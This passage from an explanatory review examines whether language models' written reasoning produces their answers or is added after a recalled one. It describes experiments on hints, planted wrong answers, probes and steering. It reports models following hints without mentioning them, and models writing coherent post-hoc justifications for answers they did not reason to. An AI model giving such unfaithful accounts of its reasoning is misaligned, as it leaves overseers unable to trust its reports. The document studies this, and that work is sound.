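These contradictions are evidence of a bias towards yes or no rather than of remembered answers. The bias affected whole groups of questions with the same form, whereas a remembered answer would belong to a particular question. Many of the questions also compare things that few people would have compared, so their answers are unlikely to have been in the training data.

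Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that a change in wording could lead a model to recall different facts. If it recalled one release date for the first question and another for the second, each chain of thought could faithfully report what it recalled, even if a date was wrong. They consider this explanation less likely because the facts tended to change in the direction of the bias, and because they found signs of the bias in the model's activations before it began to reason.

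The measure can detect a bias only when the bias leads to a wrong answer. When Gemini said that the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, its answer was correct and its argument was sound, but the same bias towards answering no may have contributed. Someone who asked only the first question would have had no reason to suspect this. The published rates are therefore little help in estimating how often correct answers come with reasons that did not produce them.

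### Hinting at an answer

Researchers can also add a hint to the unchanged question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 180. If the model changes its answer from 160 to 180, the hint caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used such biased prompts in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, such studies found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it.

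As in the word-pair study with "ocean-moon" and "Tide", the researchers know the cause because they supplied it. But the answer comes from the prompt, so these experiments do not test for memory.

A hint may affect the answer through the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the usual test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Suppose that after the hint of 180, the model misstates Jack's 80 pages per inch as 90, writes 12 × 90 = 1,080 and divides by 6 to get 180. The steps were causally relevant, because the hint influenced them and they then produced the answer. But the account fails the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues because it leaves out the hint.

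Zaman and Srivastava tested this by measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain of thought, and found that even unmentioned hints can affect the answer through it. In some models, more than half of the chains that were unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint is not enough to show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, but they do not claim that every chain is faithful.

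A model that has stored 160 as the answer might likewise write its steps first but tend to choose steps that end in 160. Those steps would help produce the answer, even though the model would not have chosen them without the stored answer. Changing the question can't reveal this, because the stored answer and the correct calculation are both 160 on the original problem.

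## What happens when the stored answer or the written reasoning is altered?

A hint changes the prompt but not the model's memory. To test the memory, researchers can store a wrong answer in the weights, as Anthropic once did by accident, and check whether the model gives that answer even when its own reasoning steps lead to a different one.

### A model that kept writing 48

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a document about the model's testing before release, describes a geometry problem from the model's training that asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the answer key wrongly listed 48, so the training rewarded the model for answering 48. In the transcript, Claude repeatedly works out 24 and then writes 48. It comments "I keep writing 48 by accident" and at one point blames a demon. The final solution correctly derives S = 24 from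 −½S = −12, but the next line gives the area as 48.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing", and its researchers examined the transcript with two tools. The first was an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features (recognizable patterns of activation) that contributed to an output. Using it, they traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before Claude had written any steps. The second was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Given the activations for one token of the problem, it described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

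The oracle's description is weak evidence on its own, because a language model can produce a plausible description that is wrong. The graph is stronger evidence, because it shows a feature that was active before the written steps began, which a slip in those steps can't explain. A miscalculation that the model didn't write down could explain it, but the known error in the answer key makes a stored answer much more likely.

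Readers could detect the stored answer only because the key contained an error. If the key had listed 24, Claude could have written the same derivation and then 24, and no reader could have told whether 24 came from the derivation or from memory.

Answer thrashing is rare. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer. Besides wrong answer keys, the model got stuck on things like variable names in code, and Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences of any kind can cause the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly less distress during the later stages of training than in other recent models, but distress is a broader category than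 answer thrashing.

We can infer little from these figures about how often models recall answers, because thrashing appears only when the stored answer and the reasoning disagree, and most stored answers are presumably correct.

### Planting wrong answers on purpose

Wang and colleagues created such disagreements deliberately. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only those that a model answered correctly. To plant a wrong answer, they chose the one the model already considered most likely and fine-tuned the model on the question paired directly with it, for eight passes through the data. Then they let the model reason as usual and checked which answer it gave.

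In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the reasoning by adding a misleading cue, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests B, to the end of the chain of thought the model had written for a question. They then had the model continue from there. In a third experiment, they gave the model with the planted answer a misleading cue as well.

They report three rates:

- The reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer in the misleading cue.
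- The retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) is the share on which it gives the planted answer.
- The post-hoc explanation rate (PER) is the share on which it gives the planted answer and its chain of thought also concludes with that answer.

Suppose a model gives the planted answer to 40 of 100 questions, and the chain of thought supports it in 25 of them. The T-PSR is then 0.40 and the PER is 0.25. In the other 15 cases, the chain of thought doesn't lead to the answer the model gives, similar to when Claude derived 24 and wrote 48.

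Both kinds of tampering changed some answers in every model and subject. When the cue and the planted answer agreed, the model gave that answer more often than with either alone. When they disagreed, some answers followed the cue and others followed the planted answer. On mathematics and logic questions, DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B followed the cue 37.8% of the time and the planted answer 38.1% of the time.

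Wang and colleagues also asked for an answer after each paragraph of the chain of thought, to track how the influence of memory and reasoning changed. In their examples where reasoning determined the final answer, the planted answer was more likely at first, but the original answer gradually became the more likely one; where memory determined it, the planted answer remained more likely throughout. A model can therefore begin with a stored answer and still reason its way to a different one.

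### Differences between subjects and models

Both success rates were lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and lower in larger models than in smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer chains of thought supporting planted answers. Models trained mainly by distillation (learning from another model's outputs) were easier to mislead than those Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning, and had clearly higher post-hoc explanation rates.

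The comparison between training methods is weaker than it looks, because the two groups also differ in their underlying models and training data. The training labels are also doubtful, since Wang and colleagues count the whole Qwen3 series as trained by reinforcement learning, while Qwen's developers say they trained the smaller models largely by distillation from bigger ones. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison when testing their own method, where they trained the same starting model in different ways.

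### Training a model to forget its answers

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. The version that Wang and colleagues used has the model attempt each question several times and gives attempt j the score

A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_j is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the question. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

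Suppose a model tries the problem about Jack's books four times. In one attempt it calculates the answer, 160. In another it recalls 160 and adds steps it didn't use to get the answer. The other two attempts are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the calculated and recalled answers both score +1. If the program could detect the recalled answer and give it no reward, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The calculated answer would then score +1.73 and the recalled one −0.58.

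No program can reliably recognize recalled answers, so Wang and colleagues tried to remove them from the model. Their method, forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), follows each round of reinforcement learning with a second update that lowers the probability of the stored answer. This update is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular information. It is meant to make the model work through its reasoning steps to reach the answer and earn a reward.

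R1-Llama-8B was trained in three ways on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions from MMLU. The first two columns of figures come from the test in which the cue and the planted answer disagree.

| Training | Followed the cue | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy in maths and logic | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct answers without steps | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
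| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that FARL improved accuracy by 22.8% over the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of that gain. The unlearning step added only 2.2 percentage points in mathematics and logic and 1.2 in other subjects. They set aside only 147 mathematics and logic questions for validation, and 2.2 points on that set would be about three questions. FARL is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is modest so far. It did not make the model worse, which was a risk because the training kept suppressing correct answers.

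The table supports the claim about reinforcement learning more firmly, because all four rows start from the same model. Reinforcement learning made the model harder to mislead in both ways, while training on correct answers without steps didn't make it less likely to follow the cue.

### What resistance to a planted answer means

Wang and colleagues interpret a low T-PSR as a sign that a model relies on reasoning. But a model might also resist a wrong answer because it has firmly memorized the right one. All their questions come from public tests, and they used only the ones each model had already answered correctly. Larger models may have memorized more of these answers, which would make them harder to mislead.

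The second row of the table fits this alternative. Training the model on correct answers without steps should, if anything, strengthen its memory of them and do little for its reasoning. Yet the share of planted answers fell from 38.1% to 31.1%. So a low T-PSR can't show that a model reasons, although a high one shows that stored answers can override its reasoning.

The R-PSR is ambiguous too. If the answer depends on the chain of thought, changing the chain should change the answer, so a high R-PSR should indicate reliance on the reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead take a low R-PSR to mean that the model is confident in its original reasoning. That may be right, but a model that ignored its chain of thought and recalled the answer would also have a low R-PSR. Also, a remark about an expert's opinion is hardly a step of reasoning, so a model that changes its answer in response may be deferring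 to authority, as many models do when a user tells them to reconsider.

A planted memory may also be unusually strong compared with a natural one. Fine-tuning repeatedly ties a question to a single letter shortly before the test, while in a model's main training the question may appear once among trillions of words, perhaps with a full solution. The rates therefore don't measure how often models use stored answers in normal operation, though Claude's 48 suggests that ordinary training can produce something similar.

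The post-hoc explanation rate may also include reasoning that helped to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues describe the chains that support a planted answer as fabricated to justify it, but the memory, like an unmentioned hint, may have acted through the steps in those chains.

Researchers could check this by giving the original model, which has no planted answer, such a chain with its conclusion removed. If the original model also reaches the planted answer, the steps can at least lead to it. If it doesn't, the altered model probably needed the stored answer to reach its conclusion.

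### Swapping activations between two models

Wang and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that determine whether an answer comes from memory or reasoning. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens when the model processes the current one. For each head in R1-Llama-8B, they trained a probe to predict from that head's activations whether the tampering would succeed. The most predictive heads were in layers 12 to 16, around the middle of the network.

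A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed the answer. They ran both the original and altered models on mathematics and logic questions for which planting had succeeded, then copied the activations of the top 5% of heads from the original model into the altered one (activation patching). This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Copying in the other direction produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads.

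These large differences show that the selected heads strongly affect the answer, but they don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the heads choose between recall and reasoning. The copied activations come from a run that ended in the original answer, and they may simply contain that answer. If so, patching would transfer the letter B from one model to the other without changing whatever process first produced it.

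Researchers could separate these explanations by taking the activations from a different question that the model had answered by reasoning and whose answer was a different letter. The model should return to the correct answer for the question it was asked if the heads select a process, but give the other question's letter if they carry an answer. The published result also covers only one model and one subject area.

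### Corrupted steps and the printed answer

Researchers can also put errors into the written steps without changing the weights. In a solution to Jack's problem, they might change 12 × 80 = 960 to 12 × 80 = 961. If accuracy falls after such changes, they usually conclude that the model relies on those steps.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in this conclusion. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 160", and an error in that line may matter more than an error elsewhere. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B a problem with a worked solution and corrupted one third of the solution at a time. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third made no difference. When Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so most of the original drop came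 from damage to that line.

Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line independently. The table gives the same model's accuracy.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line was correct, correct steps made little difference to the model's accuracy. Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. This is true on average, but when the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, and from 5% to 35% in Qwen3-8B. The models did use the steps, but often followed the printed answer when the two conflicted.

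Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when that answer came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. Larger models from the same series rarely followed it even at the end. The version with 14 billion weights did so in 6% of cases, and the version with 32 billion in 1%. Factors other than size also matter, because the newer Qwen3-14B still followed it in 48% of cases. Garcia did not test the leading commercial models, so the problem may be small or absent in them.

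A model that copies the last line is neither recalling nor reasoning, which makes the experiments by Wang and colleagues harder to interpret. Their misleading cue also names an answer at the end of the chain of thought, so their R-PSR may partly measure copying.

### Reading a solution and writing one

In most of Garcia's experiments, the model read a solution that someone else had written. Garcia also had two models write their own solutions, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. Of the problems each model eventually solved, Qwen 2.5-3B had the answer after the first step in only 3.5%, and the 7B model in 4.1%.

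So these two models seldom had the answer early, and their steps probably helped to produce it. The finding won't carry over to stronger models, since GPT-6 Astra can solve almost all problems of this kind without writing anything. The scores are also suspiciously low. The larger model solved only 49% of the problems with its full chain, fewer than the smaller one, so something in the set-up may have lowered both models' scores.

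Garcia presents one experiment as a rerun of a test by Lanham and colleagues and argues that their kind of test can give misleading results. The warning is fair for tests that leave an answer line in place, but it applies less well to Lanham and colleagues' test. They used multiple-choice questions rather than GSM8K, and their model wrote the rest of the reasoning itself after the inserted mistake, so it had no old answer line to copy.

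Garcia recommends that future studies confirm that the model does much better with the steps than with the question alone, report where the solution states its answer, and corrupt every part of the solution rather than just one. Removing the answer line can cause problems of its own. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, its accuracy was only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present.

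### Supplying the answer or the reasoning

In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the correct answer, or reasoning that led to it. (They are a different team from the one that tested Qwen2.5 for contamination.) They used the 158 altered Chinese problems from *Recitation over Reasoning*, such as the one about cars driving away from each other, and presented each problem in five forms. The reasoning came from responses that models had written after seeing the answer. The averages below are for the five models tested.

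| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89% |
| Reasoning that included the answer | 77% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 58% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46% |
| Nothing | 29% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' memories are tied to answers rather than to patterns of reasoning. The experiment can't support this, because the answers were in the prompt and not in the weights. Any competent reader would probably do better when given the answer. The reasoning was also more useful than their conclusion suggests, since it raised accuracy from 29% to 58% even with the answer masked.

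More relevantly, in their data, when the prompt gave the answer, ten models mentioned this in only about 20% of their responses on average. The rest would look to a reader like ordinary solutions, with no sign that the prompt had given the answer.

### Continuing from a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, and deleted everything after it, including the old answer line. They then had the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, explicitly correct it, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

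The main model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors had more effect on the tests where it normally did worse.

The kind of error might have explained this, because the researchers had changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two. They therefore also inserted false statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic, which led to wrong answers in 64.5%. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model could explain, and the kind of error for 0.8%.

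Jia and Mu infer that the model mostly doesn't rely on the written steps for easy tasks, but that the steps constrain its answer on hard ones. Their claim about hard tasks is more convincing. A model that reads "12 × 80 = 961" and still gives the correct answer, 160, may have remembered it, but it may also have redone the multiplication without writing it out. A good reasoner should reject a false step, so reaching the right answer despite one is no evidence that the model would have ignored a correct step.

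Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction by using another language model as a judge. The share of cases that the judge classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions. They base their main claim on the share of wrong answers because it didn't depend on those instructions.

Even a wrong answer may not come from the altered step. On a hard question, a model may have been right the first time by luck and might fail on a second attempt without any interference. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording, which suggests that the inserted errors often did have an effect. But when human annotators reviewed one group of BBH cases that a simple rule had counted as carrying the error forward, they reclassified 40% as ignoring it. So the true effect on BBH may be smaller than 40.9%.

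Some of the inserted errors also stated a wrong answer, for example that the answer was clearly B, which reintroduces the printed answer that Garcia warns about. But all five kinds of false statement had more effect on BBH than on MMLU, so copying a stated answer can't explain the whole pattern.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Editing the text of a reasoning step leaves the model's knowledge intact. If a researcher changes 960 to 961, the model still has whatever it needs to multiply 12 by 80. Tutek and colleagues therefore tried to remove the content of a step from the model's weights in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They had a model write a chain of thought, used unlearning to suppress one step, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer often changed on multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts.

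This test is better than editing the text for checking whether a model recalled its answer. If the model retrieves 160 through a direct link from Jack's problem, it should still give 160 after losing the fact that 12 × 80 = 960. If it works the answer out, it should have trouble, even if it does the multiplication without writing it down. But a changed answer would show only that the model needed the information in the step, not that it needed to write the step down.

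Unlearning is also hard to confine to one fact. An update that suppresses "12 × 80 = 960" may weaken other arithmetic or the stored link to 160, which would make a recalled answer look like a reasoned one. The model may also keep the fact in another form and go on using it, which would make a reasoned answer look recalled. Researchers would need to confirm that the model can no longer multiply 12 by 80 in other problems, that it can still do similar calculations, and that erasing an unrelated step of the same length leaves 160 unchanged.

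## Can the answer be read inside the model before the reasoning is written?

Researchers can look for an early answer by measuring a model's activations just before it writes its first step, without changing the question, the text or the weights. Anthropic's researchers traced one sign of an early answer, a "say 48" feature, in a single transcript. With a probe, researchers can look for such signs across hundreds of questions.

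### How to build a probe

The simplest probe compares two averages. Researchers have a model answer several hundred yes-or-no questions with a chain of thought, and record its activations at one layer for the last token before the chain begins. They average the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, do the same for those it answered with no, and subtract:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

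Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the activations were (4, 1) and (6, 3) for two questions the model went on to answer yes, and (1, 2) and (3, 4) for two it went on to answer no. The averages are (5, 2) for yes and (2, 3) for no, and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (3, −1).

To score a new question, the researchers take the cosine of the angle between its activations and w. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Activations of (4, 2) score 0.71 and activations of (1, 4) score −0.08, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to be a yes. The AUROC measures how well these scores separate yes from no.

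The labels are the model's final answers, whether right or wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also tracks the final answer, and points out that the answer a model settles on early can therefore be wrong.

### Answers that were readable before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built such probes for five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few statements about how some items are ordered. The researchers used 500 questions of each kind to build the probes and another 500 to test them. They also shuffled which option was A and which was B, so that the probes could not succeed by detecting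 a preference for a letter.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, and how much the written steps raised accuracy on average.

| Task | AUROC before the first step | Average gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points |

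Cox and colleagues attribute the probes' low scores on logical deduction to the models' need to work out those answers in writing. This is only part of the explanation, because the written steps helped almost as much with sports, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, contrary to what their explanation would suggest, AUROC was highest for Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from its steps (24 points), and lowest for Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which are hard to predict.

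The probes could reach an AUROC near 1.0 whether the models had memorized the answers or reasoned them out silently. One of the anachronism questions has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model can answer it by comparing the date of the battle with the period when iPhones existed, and it would answer differently if the man had a radio. By the definitions used here, an answer reached this way is reasoned, even if the reasoning is silent. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, they mostly got general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They conclude that the probes detect a judgment about the question, and that the answer follows from this judgment.

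The early answers could also change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But a subtly wrong chain of thought made every model change more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats this and similar work as having established that models encode answers early. Its own method describes the activations in ordinary language, without training a probe, and the results depended on how a question was worded.

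### Pushing the answer the other way

To check whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative one towards no. In the two-number example, α = 1 turns (1, 4) into (4, 3), which raises its score from −0.08 to 0.57. The researchers tried strengths up to 20 in each direction, on questions the model had first answered correctly.

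Any strong disturbance can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. As a control, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. At high strengths, the share of answers that changed levelled off at around 50%. Steering along w changed more answers than the control did for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random pushes disturbed less.

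The direction clearly affects the answer. It is less clear that an early answer normally works this way, because Cox and colleagues added w at every token the model wrote, including the answer itself. The steering may simply have made "yes" more likely at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering just before the final answer.

The results were also quite different for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any answers on any task. So on anachronisms, the researchers could predict the answer in advance but could rarely change it by steering along the direction that predicted it. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they have written.

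### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

When steering turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether the chain of thought contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation | Hallucination |

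One question asks whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Without steering, the model correctly called the sentence implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible, which is a confabulation. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that statement implausible.

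In a random sample of 200 classified chains, 54% were hallucinations. The two failures that Cox and colleagues had predicted, confabulation and non-entailment, made up 24% and 20%. GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 82% of cases when it classified the sample again. The frequent hallucinations suggest that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the written steps, shows that the answer bypassed those steps. They may be right, but a push on the answer token would also produce non-entailment. In the confabulations, the push may have affected the answer through the written steps, as an unmentioned hint can. The experiment does show that a model can write a coherent argument for an answer that researchers have pushed it towards.

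### Following the answer through the chain of thought

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked how early an answer became readable in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

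- A probe used the activations for all the text so far.
- The researchers cut the chain short and forced the model to answer.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had settled on, or said that it had not settled on one.

A single-token probe like Cox and colleagues' performed near chance here. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to give weight to. They think a model updates its answer at particular tokens, so no single position reliably contains it.

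On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model goes on writing as if it were undecided. They measured it by comparing how steeply the accuracy curves rose. Suppose that over a chain whose length counts as 1, the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and the reader's from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the gap is 0.45. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is 0, because each stretch of text adds as much to the reader's accuracy as to the probe's.

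| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and nearly the same whether it is measured with the probe or with forced answers. It is much weaker for GPT-OSS. Because the measure compares slopes and not levels, it misses constant differences. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout, the gap would be 0, even though the probe would be detecting information missing from the written reasoning the whole time. The reader could also decline to name an answer, while the probe always had to pick one, which probably widened the difference early in the chain.

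Boppana and colleagues explain the result by saying that MMLU questions mainly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions require several steps of reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not test whether any particular answer was stored, and a strong model could also work out many MMLU answers silently. Their comparison of model sizes fits both explanations, because larger models have stored more facts and can also work out more without writing it down. On MMLU, a probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answers almost immediately, while the probe for its smallest offshoot, with 1.5 billion weights, started near chance.

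### What backtracking adds

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just realized something. These remarks seem to be more than a habit of style, because they are less common when the model's answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues compared 215 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, with the other 307. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in the high-confidence responses and 4.5% in the rest.

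A change of direction in the text is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the answer was still open, since such changes were still nearly half as common in responses where the probe detected no doubt at all. Boppana and colleagues write that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but a roughly twofold difference is too small to support that claim. The timing was also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before them, and the results varied with the length of the window the researchers examined.

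When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. Then the model identified the question as being about Python 3 rather than Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The model can therefore still change its answer after the probe has predicted it with high confidence.

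### An early answer that needed the steps

An answer can also settle long before the chain ends because the model has finished working it out. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only chains that seemed necessary, leaving out every question the model answered correctly without one. They cut each chain off after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it.

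Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B reached that jump after 13% to 23% of its chain, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The models then kept checking and questioning their answers, with almost no effect on the result. Because these models had failed without any reasoning steps, they can't have had a stored answer ready to give at once. An answer fixed a fifth of the way through the chain may still depend on the reasoning up to that point. By contrast, the small Qwen models that Garcia stopped after each step rarely had the answer after the first step.

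Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first case they also deleted the rest of the chain, so the model had no intact text to help it recover.

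Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the jump depended more on the model family than on question difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that a model could answer immediately, and these probably account for much of the gap on MMLU.

### Comparing the written steps with the circuit behind them

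Probes for the final answer reveal little about the individual steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a detector, CIE-Scorer, that examines each sentence of a rationale. It uses attribution graphs, the kind of diagram Anthropic used to trace the 48.

Tracing a whole chain of thought takes too much memory, so CIE-Scorer picks a few tokens in each sentence that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the sentence and what follows it. It traces the features that contributed to these tokens and condenses the resulting graph for each sentence into a list of numbers. It makes a second list for each sentence from the model's ordinary activations to represent the written reasoning.

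The two sets of lists become two networks of linked sentences. CIE-Scorer finds the best match between the networks and measures the remaining differences in the sentences and the links between them. Shen and colleagues trained it on chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so that the measured difference would be small for faithful chains and large for unfaithful ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the labels in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the test.

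In post-hoc rationales, the content tended to differ more than the links (correlations of 0.58 for content and 0.22 for links). In chains whose steps did not properly connect with the question or the answer, the links differed more (0.61 for links and 0.24 for content). The detector could therefore help identify what is wrong with a rationale, as well as whether something is wrong.

It still can't identify which answers were retrieved from memory, because a reasoned answer can also come with an unfaithful rationale, as Claude's sum did. The comparison is also less direct than it sounds, because both networks come from the model's activations, and training adjusts them to agree with human judgments. A high score means a chain resembles those that people labelled unfaithful, which may or may not be because the graphs have captured the real process.

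### Answers that lock in at early layers

*MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, later renamed LogitTrace, meant to detect memory itself. It looks at the moment when the model writes the first digit of the answer and measures how early in the stack of layers the answer becomes readable, rather than how early in the text.

To find out, the researchers take the activations after each layer and convert them into token probabilities as if that layer were the last one. They keep only the digits and rescale:

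p_ℓ(d) = probability of digit d at layer ℓ / total probability of all ten digits at layer ℓ

For Jack's books, the first digit of the answer is 1. If the digit 1 has a probability of 0.03 at layer 8 and all ten digits together have 0.05, then p₈(1) = 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. The idea is that a memorized answer should dominate after a few layers, while a calculated one should build up gradually.

He and colleagues found that this was too simple, because several digits often remained candidates even in problems the model had not seen. They therefore trained a small neural network to recognize the whole pattern. For each layer, it receives the ten digit probabilities, the highest one, a measure of how spread out they are, and the change in each of these from the previous layer.

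The contaminated examples were older competition problems that the model answered exactly right. The clean examples came from tests published after the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones. On reworded problems, it flagged 63.1% and 2.2%, which was much better than methods that rely on exact wording. On problems translated into French, it flagged only 20.0% of the contaminated ones.

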